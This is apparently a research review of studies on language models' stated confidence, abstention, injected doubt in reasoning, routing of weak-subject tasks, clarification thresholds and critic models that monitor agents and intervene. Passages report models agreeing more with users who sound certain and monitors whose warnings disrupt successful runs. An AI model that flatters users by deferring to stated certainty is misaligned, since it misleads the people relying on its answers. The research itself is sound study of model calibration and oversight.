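The median for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro because the model replied "100" more than 98% of the time. The contrast between verbal and log-probability confidence has exceptions. On SimpleQA, log-probability confidence also had sizeable gaps for Gemma 3 (+0.14) and GPT-4o (+0.10).

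Reasoning models showed the same pattern in their verbal confidence. Kumaran tested four of them on four question sets, including HLE, and found a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Log-probabilities are a weaker comparison here because a reasoning model has often settled on one option by the time it writes its answer, so the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty.

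### Is the gap just a product of the cutoff?

A positive gap doesn't prove that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below a fixed cutoff, the estimate predicts every abstention, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge its answers. The gap would then be large even though the model was honestly reporting its estimate.

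Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation with a residual analysis. For each model and question set, a linear regression predicted verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, the best available indicator of correctness. The residual is the part of the verbal rating that the regression does not predict. Suppose a model has the same log-probability confidence in two answers but calls one "Likely" and the other "Unlikely". If that difference reflects additional evidence about the truth, the "Likely" answer should be right more often. If it is only noise in the report, it should predict neither correctness nor the later choice.

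For the ten-label ratings, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). Kumaran also reversed the analysis, removing from log-probability confidence whatever verbal confidence could explain. What remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer. This component varies in strength. For GPT-4o's labels on SimpleQA, the residual AUROC for abstention was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

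The analysis also assumes that noise affects only the model's confidence report. Random error that affected both the rating and the later choice would produce the same pattern, so the extra component could be shared error rather than a distinct disposition to commit. In either case, part of the rating predicts the model's later choice but carries no information about the truth.

### A shared state behind the rating and the choice

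Kumaran then looked for this component inside Gemma 4, using probes on the activations at the token just after Gemma's answer, before any prompt asked it to commit or abstain. One probe predicted that later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, so moving along one hardly changed the position along the other. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROC for the later choice was only 0.68. Most of the signal therefore appeared after Gemma had processed the options and answered.

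This internal signal was nearly binary. The activations formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the questions, close to Gemma's abstention rate of 15.3%. The signal could be described as an early decision rather than a degree of confidence, though not necessarily a final decision. GPT-4o's choices, at least, still depended on the later prompt. When Kumaran removed the warning to be careful, its abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6%.

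To test whether the state affected the choice, Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. Subtracting the overlap left a direction specific to verbal confidence:

v_specific = v_verbal − (v_verbal · u)u,

where u is the log-probability direction scaled to length 1. Both directions came from prompts without an abstain option, which avoids the main problem with the earlier steering experiment.

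Kumaran applied the specific direction while Gemma was deciding whether to answer. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, perhaps because the abstention rate was already low. The part specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often Gemma abstained. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

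Kumaran concludes from the steering result only that the verbal report and the later choice reflect a shared internal state, not that the report causes the choice. The written rating could not have influenced the later choice, because the prompt for that choice showed the model its answer but not its rating.

The explanation that a model's stated confidence and its behavior have a shared source fits these results better than the other two explanations for why they match. A rating of "Almost certain" helps predict whether the model will stand by its answer, but it is a much weaker sign that the answer is right, which is what a user usually wants to know.

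### Why RiskEval's models hardly abstained

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a finding similar to RiskEval's. It told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. They rarely abstained on mathematics, medical or science questions, even when the penalty was 100 points.

These results are compatible with the DeepMind studies in one important respect. Those studies measured which questions a model abstains on, while RiskEval measured whether it abstains often enough given the penalty. A model can use confidence to choose which questions to answer and still set its cutoff too high or too low. GPT-4o did this by abstaining when it should have answered, so it would also have broken RiskEval's rule.

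That doesn't explain why RiskEval's models almost never abstained at all. Its set-up differed from the earlier DeepMind experiment in several ways at once.

| | DeepMind, instructed thresholds | RiskEval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | A confidence threshold | A penalty, from which the model must work out the threshold |
| Reply | One digit, with "5" for abstaining | An answer or "ABSTAIN", with confidence stated afterwards |
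| Meaning of abstaining | Asking an all-knowing model | Scoring zero |
| Models | Four models answering without reasoning | Ten models, two of which reason at length |

Differences in wording are the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers have changed the wording while keeping the model and questions the same. Gemma's response was nearly as flat as the curves in RiskEval with the original threshold prompt, but not with a paraphrase of it. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) gives an older example, in which GPT-4 switched from a wrong answer to abstaining when the prompt encouraged it to. RiskEval's prompts instead encouraged answering, by asking for the model's "best answer". But Wang and colleagues added a reminder to abstain if unsure and found that a clearer instruction is not always enough.

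Stating the threshold removes a calculation that a model might get wrong or skip, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient to change whether a model answers. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to stated thresholds, but Moon's small models did not. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, models refused more as the penalty rose, although the prompt gave them only the points and not a threshold.

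The multiple-choice format may encourage abstention by listing it as an option. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA was originally a multiple-choice set, and models hardly abstained on it in either RiskEval or *Honesty over Accuracy*. Asking separately whether to abstain may matter more. In Kumaran's follow-up, reasoning models reviewed a finished answer and only had to commit to it or abstain. They abstained on between 4% and 46% of questions, depending on the model and question set, and always more often when the answer was wrong.

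Recent models can decline often when told they may, but the rate varies widely between models. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 recent models on 15,000 questions, giving each model the same hint that it could refuse. Half of the questions had no proper answer because they lacked information or contained false premises. The models refused between 59% and 92% of these unanswerable questions.

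Lei and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more likely to answer. When they switched reasoning on in MiMo V2.5, the share of questions it answered rose from 49.9% to 68.9%, while its refusals of unanswerable questions fell from 82.1% to 57.6%. The same tendency might have reduced abstention in RiskEval's reasoning models. This is an inference, since spotting a faulty question is a different task from judging whether one's own answer might be wrong. It also wouldn't explain the results for RiskEval's other models.

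None of these studies varied the threshold, format, wording and model one at a time on the same questions, so how much each contributed can also only be inferred. An experimenter could start with Gemini 3 Flash and HLE, which appear in both RiskEval and Kumaran's follow-up. The experimenter could keep RiskEval's penalties and replace only the request for a "best answer", then state the threshold, and then move the decision to a separate prompt. Testing whether a written confidence figure has its own effect would also require showing the model that figure in some runs and withholding it in others.

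## Doubt written into the model's reasoning by someone else

Kumaran kept the model's confidence rating out of the later prompt. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) instead left the confidence figure in the model's reasoning, changed the number and let the model continue. Theron's study tests whether stated confidence falls when a solution goes wrong and whether a low figure changes what the model writes next.

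The study tested four small open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. They solved school and competition mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote a tag with two percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that every step so far was right (the "on-track" figure). Each model attempted 400 or 550 problems eight times each, for a total of 15,200 attempts across the four models.

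Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, so that the model had a realistic chance of recovering from an error. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. It could see a reference solution but not the confidence tags. It found errors in 2,017 attempts. In a separate check on 100 solutions with known errors, it identified the exact step where the first error occurred in 85.

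### Confidence at the first error

At the first wrong step, the average on-track figure ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. The figure dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

To test whether the on-track figure could separate good steps from bad, Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track. This makes late steps more likely to be off track than early ones, and a step's position alone predicted whether it was off track with an AUROC of about 0.7. Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position. The AUROC then ranged from 0.500 (chance) for Phi-4, which put the figure at almost 100% after nearly every step, to 0.561 for Llama.

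The figures also did not reflect how risk accumulates across steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At the first error, Qwen's on-track figure averaged 9.2 points above the product of its step figures.

Theron's data do not show why stated confidence stayed so high. The models may have been unable to spot their errors, or may have been committed to what they had just written. They may also have had some internal sign of error that the stated percentage did not reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some support to this last explanation. It reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that a measure computed from their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially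 better than their stated confidence does.

### Changing the number

In the second experiment, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%. Another version kept the original tag and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error", with the appropriate step number. Half the runs used the original instructions, and the other half added a rule to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track figure was below 50%. There were 27,568 continuations in total, including those from similar runs that started from correct steps.

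The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer after an error, in percent.

| Model | Original tag | 95% tag | 10% tag | "Wait" sentence | 10% tag, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 38.5 |

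Without the rule, the 10% tag raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points over the 95% tag. Theron used the 95% tag as the baseline because it differs from the 10% tag only in the number. Compared with the original tag, the gain was 1.8 to 21.5 points. Phi-4 had the largest gain, but it made so few errors that its results come from only 25 cut-off solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for its 24.5% success rate runs from 12.5% to 38.0%.

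Inserted doubt also did harm when it followed a correct step. Every model reached the right answer less often with Theron's 10% tag than with the 95% tag. Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 76.2% to 53.4% with the rule in the prompt.

The models seem to have reacted to the number without first checking whether it was justified. Theron searched the continuations for signs of rethinking, such as "wait" or "recalculate". With the rule and the 10% tag, these signs appeared in 92.3% of Llama's continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. For Phi-4, the rate was 83.5% in both cases.

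In these models, then, a confidence figure strongly influenced the output but was a poor self-report. The edit was off-policy, though, because the models almost never wrote a figure near 10% unprompted.

### When an outside flag helps

Theron suggests that a separate monitor could check each step and insert the low tag when it suspects an error. Whether this helps depends on the monitor's precision p, the share of its flags that mark real errors. Let g be the gain in the success rate when the flag is right and h the loss when it is a false alarm. The average change per flag is

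p·g − (1 − p)·h.

The flag helps if p·g > (1 − p)·h, or equivalently if p > h/(g + h). For Llama without the rule, g is 10.2 points and h is 13.0, so the precision p must exceed 13.0/23.2, or 56%.

| Model | Rule in the prompt | Gain g (points) | Loss h (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
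| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The rule lowers the threshold for Qwen and Phi-4 but raises it for Llama and Mistral. Phi-4's 20.5% is uncertain because its loss on correct steps with the rule was not statistically significant.

These thresholds may be too low for a real system, because they compare a 10% tag with a 95% tag, while a real system would choose between inserting doubt and leaving the text alone. Theron did not run the original tags on correct steps, so we can't tell from the data. If the original tags do as well on correct steps as the 95% tag, Mistral's threshold without the rule rises from 67% to about 81%, because its gain on errors shrinks to 1.8 points. The thresholds also apply only to problems the model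 can sometimes solve, since g is zero on a problem it never solves and no flag can help.

A monitor can seem accurate and still fall below the precision threshold, because most steps are correct. For example, if one step in 20 is a first error, a monitor that catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will raise 40 correct flags and about 48 false ones in 1,000 steps. Its precision is then 46%, which would be enough for Qwen but not for Llama or Mistral. False alarms also accumulate within a solution. Theron calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate, a solution whose first error is at step six has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

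Llama's own drops in confidence would also fall short of the 56% precision required for Llama. Excluding final steps, Theron counted 44 drops of at least ten points at a first error and 44 in solutions without errors. Using these drops as flags would give 50% precision and miss more than nine in ten errors.

*Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a system that raises the flag without a second model. It calculates confidence as the model writes and pauses the model when confidence falls below a threshold. It then asks the model to review its partial solution, adds the correction to the text and lets the model continue. Theron's formula applies here too, with the review prompt in place of the 10% tag.

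### Phrases of certainty and doubt in prompts

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, followed trivia questions with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let GPT-3 complete it. Across 50 phrases and four sets of questions, GPT-3 was 47% accurate after expressions of uncertainty and 40% accurate after expressions of certainty.

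On TriviaQA, one of the question sets, GPT-3's accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", but 63% with no phrase. The difference between the two phrases therefore does not show that doubt made GPT-3 more careful. When the phrase included a percentage, accuracy was usually highest when the stated certainty was 70% to 90%, and it fell at 100%.

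Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating patterns in its training data. In a large collection of posts from question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared more than twice as often in questions as in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers. A phrase of doubt may therefore have made the text look more like an answer.

The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82.2% right after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty. It may not be stable even within one model. Zhou and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, was about five points more accurate after hedges. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried two phrases of each kind on the same model and found no such advantage. On one set of questions, accuracy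 ranged only from 35.0% to 36.7% and was highest after "It must be".

An expression of doubt can also work as an indirect instruction to check the answer. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) separated the effect of doubt from that of an explicit instruction by giving six small models the same 6,400 tasks with self-doubt wording, an instruction to check, both or neither. The models included three of Theron's four. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the self-doubt wording raised Qwen's accuracy by 12.1 points and the instruction to check raised it by 15.0. Adding self-doubt wording to the instruction to check raised accuracy by only another 0.6 points, which could be chance.

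Adding self-doubt to the checking instruction changed accuracy by −1.43 to +2.59 points, depending on the model. These figures are averages over prompts that did and did not ask for visible reasoning. Ahuja and colleagues tested only one wording of each instruction, so other expressions of doubt might do better or worse.

Recent tests on larger models mostly concern the user's stated certainty, and they measure agreement instead of accuracy. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a sentence for or against one answer to questions with no agreed answer, and varied how certain it sounded. The six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, generally followed the user more as the stated certainty rose. When the sentence was a command, Llama 4 Scout chose the reference answer about twice as often after a weak command for it as after a weak command against it, and about 68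 times as often when the commands were strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, and on debate questions it tended to move against a user who sounded certain. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, also found that agreement rises steadily with the user's stated certainty.

Certainty may matter less when the question has a short factual answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the user's proposed answer separately from the words expressing a stance, and found that the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

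Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found another drop at 100%, but on a different task. They gave models a statement such as "I am 100% confident that" something was true, then asked whether the user was that confident of it. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. In the five largest of their ten open models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% for stated confidence up to 80%, but fell by 18 to 48 points at 100%. Many errors came from checking the claim instead of answering the question, and telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy considerably.

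### Larger models and reasoning models

Theron warns that the results may not extend to models with 70 billion parameters or more, or to models trained to reason at length. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracks the chance of being right more closely in reasoning models than in others. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on logic problems fell from 0.767 before the model solved them to 0.695 afterwards, both well above chance. These figures concern whole answers, which may be easier to judge than single steps.

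Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. After the calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the model's wrong answers had a stated confidence of 50% or less.

Reasoning models often express doubt without anyone pointing out an error. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct solutions by nine open reasoning models, inserted wrong steps, false facts or irrelevant text, and let each model continue its own solution. The models usually still reached the right answer. They normally expressed doubt in about 15% of their sentences. This rate rose right after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

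When a wrong step was inserted into the models' reasoning, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of logic problems they usually solved by less than one percentage point, since they mostly recovered anyway. After a passage of unrelated reasoning, adding "Wait" raised that share by 7 to 21 points, depending on where the passage appeared. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the share of later sentences that expressed doubt fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. The paraphrase also changed other features of the style, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

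Recovering from these insertions may be easier than catching a natural mistake, because another model wrote the wrong steps and every model had already solved the problems. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors, but the skill carried over poorly to the models' own errors. Even when a model caught one of its own errors, it often made the same mistake again.

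## Telling models their weak subjects, and enforcing a rule instead

Theron's tags suggested to a model that one step might be wrong. A developer who has tested a model can also tell it which subjects it tends to get wrong. *MIRROR* (Jason Wang, 2026) tested whether models use this information when deciding which parts of a task to do themselves, and compared this with having a program decide for them. Telling the models their scores did not reduce their errors in weak subjects. The program greatly reduced those errors, but much of the reduction came from giving the models less to do.

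### One task under four conditions

MIRROR tested 16 models with between 3 and 671 billion parameters, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy on a bank of 5,000 questions in eight subjects, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. A subject counts as weak if the model's accuracy in it is below the model's own median, so even a very good model has weak subjects.

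Experiment 9 then used 597 agent tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. Of these, 297 were the same for every model, and Wang matched the other 300 to individual models' strengths and weaknesses. The main outcome was the confident failure rate:

confident failure rate = weak-subject parts the model answered itself and got wrong / all weak-subject parts.

Suppose a model is good at arithmetic and weak at spatial reasoning. Its task is to work out what a van costs to hire for three days and whether a wardrobe will fit inside it.

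1. With no information about its scores, the model answers both parts and wrongly concludes that the wardrobe fits. That is a confident failure.
2. The prompt now includes the model's test scores, which show that it does badly on spatial questions. If it answers anyway and is wrong, that is still a confident failure.
3. The prompt also tells the model how to act on its scores, for example by handing over parts in its weak subjects. The model still makes the decision.
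4. A router, a program outside the model, applies the limits. It sends the wardrobe question to a person or a tool, whatever the model would have done.

In the fourth case, the person might also say that the wardrobe fits, which would give the same wrong answer without a confident failure.

### What the scores and the router changed

The confident failure rates below are averages over all 16 models. Wang reports the other outcomes for 11 of them, as shares of all parts, including those in strong subjects. The last column is the number of parts a model got right divided by the number it kept.

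| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts handed over | Parts the model got right itself | Accuracy on parts it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 10.2% | 32.4% | 36% |
| Scores | 0.605 | 15.3% | 31.0% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 0.514 | 23.5% | 28.8% | 38% |
| Router | 0.143 | 54.3% | 21.0% | 46% |

The scores alone made no significant difference to the failure rate (p = 0.90). They may still have changed what the models did, since the share of parts the models handed over rose by about five percentage points. If so, the models did not direct the extra caution to the subjects where their scores were low.

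Adding the instruction lowered the rate by a statistically significant nine points, so Wang's summary that "only architectural constraint is effective" is too strong. But accuracy on the parts the models kept hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the models hand over more work without making them much better at choosing which work.

Wang concludes that models have partial knowledge of their own abilities but don't act on it, a failure of control rather than monitoring. Experiment 9 can't establish that models have this knowledge, because the scores came from outside tests. Wang's main measure of self-knowledge is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and when it answers freely. An absolute difference can't be negative, so a positive value in every model is little evidence that the models know their limits.

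### The cost in finished work

A part the model hands over can't count as a confident failure, so some of the router's success follows from how confident failure is defined. A router that blocked every weak-subject part would have a confident-failure rate of zero even if nobody then did the work. Wang doesn't explain why the rate in the experiment was 0.143 rather than zero.

We can roughly estimate how much of the fall in the confident failure rate is automatic by supposing that parts were handed over at random. The models kept about 90% of parts when given no information and 46% with the router. A random router that also left them 46% would have cut the rate to about 0.31, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the drop that Wang observed. The remaining third or so is a better estimate than the full drop of what knowing the weak subjects added, although the two sets of figures cover different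 numbers of models.

The router also reduced the share of parts that models finished correctly on their own from 32.4% to 21.0%. By Wang's count, the models would have correctly finished 38.7% of the parts that the router handed over.

Whether more work gets done correctly overall depends on who receives these parts. If the recipient is always right, total success rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. In a separate test of 540 handed-over parts, however, people and tools were right only 50.2% of the time. Wang therefore recalculated the result for less reliable recipients, in an analysis where the models without a router got 37.3% of parts right. With the router, the published figures lie close to a straight line:

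share of parts done correctly = 0.226 + 0.497 × recipient's accuracy.

If the recipient is right 50% of the time, the share done correctly rises ten points to 47.5%. The router breaks even when the recipient is right about 30% of the time. If nobody does the handed-over parts, the share falls to about 23%.

The router uses past test results to choose which parts to hand over by subject. Wang also simulated handing over the same share of parts, 48.4%, but choosing those whose answers had the lowest confidence. This lowered the confident failure rate from about 63% to 31.7%, while routing by subject lowered it to zero. The comparison favours routing by subject, because errors in strong subjects don't count. But choosing parts at random would have lowered the rate to about 33%, so in this simulation the confidence scores were almost useless for finding failures in weak subjects.

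### Why the paper reports both 76% and 62%

The 76% reduction is the fall from 0.600 to 0.143. Wang never defines the 62%, but it matches the paper's drop from 562 silent failures per 1,000 without the router to 214 with it.

The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of baseline. Experiment 9 used three task formats: one where the model used tools freely, one where it made a decision at set checkpoints, and one without tools. The router ran only in the first two and cut the rate by about 60% in each. The 76% figure appears to compare those runs with the 0.600 baseline, which covers all three formats. The 62% figure is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison.

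Other choices also change the size of the effect. A sensitivity check that again defines weak subjects by the median gives a fall from 0.516 to 0.242, or 53%. In another check, 28% of the task parts had no result because calls to the models failed. Leaving them out gives an average reduction of 73%, while counting them as wrong gives 56%.

These discrepancies matter more because Wang wrote the paper alone and works independently, without a research group that might have caught them. Another is that the text gives 0.937 as the highest confident failure rate without information, but the results list 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. A checking model also flagged 54 of the 297 shared tasks for review, although a human audit of 50 items from the experiment agreed with the automatic labels on 98%. The router lowered the confident failure rate in every version of the analysis, so the direction of the effect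 is much more certain than its size.

### Asking for clarification above a threshold

MIRROR's router relied on past accuracy. A rule can instead use the uncertainty a model states during the task, as the code applied to RiskEval's answers did. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) applied such a rule to vague requests.

At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then its request uncertainty, a number from 0 to 1. Zero means the request specifies every detail, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice the user probably cares about, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. It then writes its action and, separately, its confidence in that action. An agent can therefore rate a request as clear but report low confidence in its action, or the reverse.

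Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on a simulated web shop (WebShop) and on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld). Half of the requests had details removed. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on. In two comparison methods, the agent stated only its confidence in each action, and only one method kept those figures in the agent's history. Both also told the agent to ask if the request was unclear.

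The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague requests) with recall (the share of vague requests about which it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Average F1, WebShop | Average F1, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Action confidence only | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Action confidence, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Request uncertainty with a 0.5 threshold | 0.46 | 0.68 |
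| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper. An agent that always asks has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, because half of the requests are vague. The threshold method beat both comparison methods, but on WebShop it scored well below always asking. It made the right choice about whether to ask on 49% of WebShop tasks, no better than chance, and on 68% of ALFWorld tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the vague WebShop requests.

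The threshold itself did affect some models' behaviour. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 62% of vague requests at a threshold of 0.25, 48% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.75. DeepSeek's rate stayed above 90% at all three thresholds.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rule. The prompt also defined vagueness in detail and told the agent to "be meticulous" in looking for it, which could have made the agent ask more often even without a number. Matsnev presents the rule both as an instruction in the prompt and as a test in the algorithm, so it's also unclear whether code enforced the rule or the model had to apply it itself.

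The extra self-assessment may have made the agents less successful. Averaged over five sets of tasks, their success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest comparison method to 27.0% with the threshold method. Matsnev attributes this to the agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear, but a drop this small could also be chance, since each average covers at most 2,500 runs (100 for each model on each set of tasks). DeepSeek's success rate on the vague version of ALFWorld fell much further, from 54.0% to 22.9%.

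### Accurate warnings that make agents worse

Asking a question or handing over part of a task brings in outside information, whereas a warning leaves the work with the same agent, which may react badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

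On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With the same critic, GLM-4.7's rate stayed at about 70%. None of the interventions improved any of the three agents on HotPotQA or on GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks.

The reason is that an intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the system rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

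p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). This resembles the break-even rule for Theron's flags, but here p describes the agent's failures and not the precision of the warnings. The critic's mistakes are already part of r and d.

On ALFWorld, the failure rate was high enough for intervention to help. In a trial on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of its failing runs into successes and about 56% of its successful runs into failures, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The expected change in the success rate was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. For MiniMax, the researchers put the ratio of disruption (d) to recovery (r) at 7.3 to 1. The break-even failure rate is above 50% whenever d is larger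 than r, and MiniMax failed only 36% of HotPotQA tasks, so intervention would be expected to lower its success rate there.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. Undoing a single action could make the agent abandon a correct answer, start an unnecessary search and trigger more warnings. Timing the interventions more accurately helped little. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions.

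Even perfect prediction of failures would have had limited value. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have gained 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and keeping the better result, with perfect knowledge of which was better, would have gained 7 to 11 points, because choosing between finished runs doesn't disturb either of them.

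A high AUROC can also overstate how well a predictor can tell whether a particular run will fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that differences in task difficulty can produce a high score. A predictor that identifies hard tasks will forecast many failures correctly, but retrying a task beyond the agent's ability won't help. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Differences in difficulty may also have raised the score of Vasudev and colleagues' critic, since its 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks.

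### Learning where a correction helps

If predicting failure is not enough, a system can instead learn to predict the effect of a correction. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The method, which the paper calls steering, inserts a message into the agent's context rather than changing its activations.

They started with 1,864 runs on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. At every step except the last, they inserted each of four kinds of message and let the agent finish. The messages were the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critic's feedback, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on the agent's past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations, and they compared the scores with those of the original runs.

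They also calculated 14 measures of uncertainty at each step, mostly from token probabilities. On AppWorld, these measures together separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But they poorly predicted where a message would help. When the researchers ranked the steps of each failed run by uncertainty and by the benefit of an advice message, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 for the best measure. The first wrong step was often not the best place for a message either. In runs that a message could rescue, that step usually came in the last third, while messages helped most in the middle.

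The researchers therefore trained a statistical model on the measured outcomes. It estimates the value of a message at step t as

V(t) = expected score with the message − score without it, given the uncertainty measures.

The system inserts advice at the step with the highest estimated value, but only if that value exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the system would disturb at most 5% to 30% of the successful training runs. It can give advice during a run, or go back to an earlier step of a finished run before anyone accepts the result. The table shows the second use for two of the three sets of tasks. The last column subtracts the effect of re-running the agent from the same step without a message.

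| Tasks and agent | Success without messages | Success with learned messages | Gain (points) | Gain beyond re-running (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 25.9 | 17.3 |

Across all 12 combinations of tasks, agent and mode of use, scores rose by 7.8 points on average. Part of the gain came from leaving some runs without a message, since inserting one into every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's success by 9.9 points. The gain also depended on what the system was trained to predict. When Li and colleagues trained the same system to predict failure instead of the benefit of a message, Gemma's success on finished AppWorld runs rose only from 69.0% to 69.3%.

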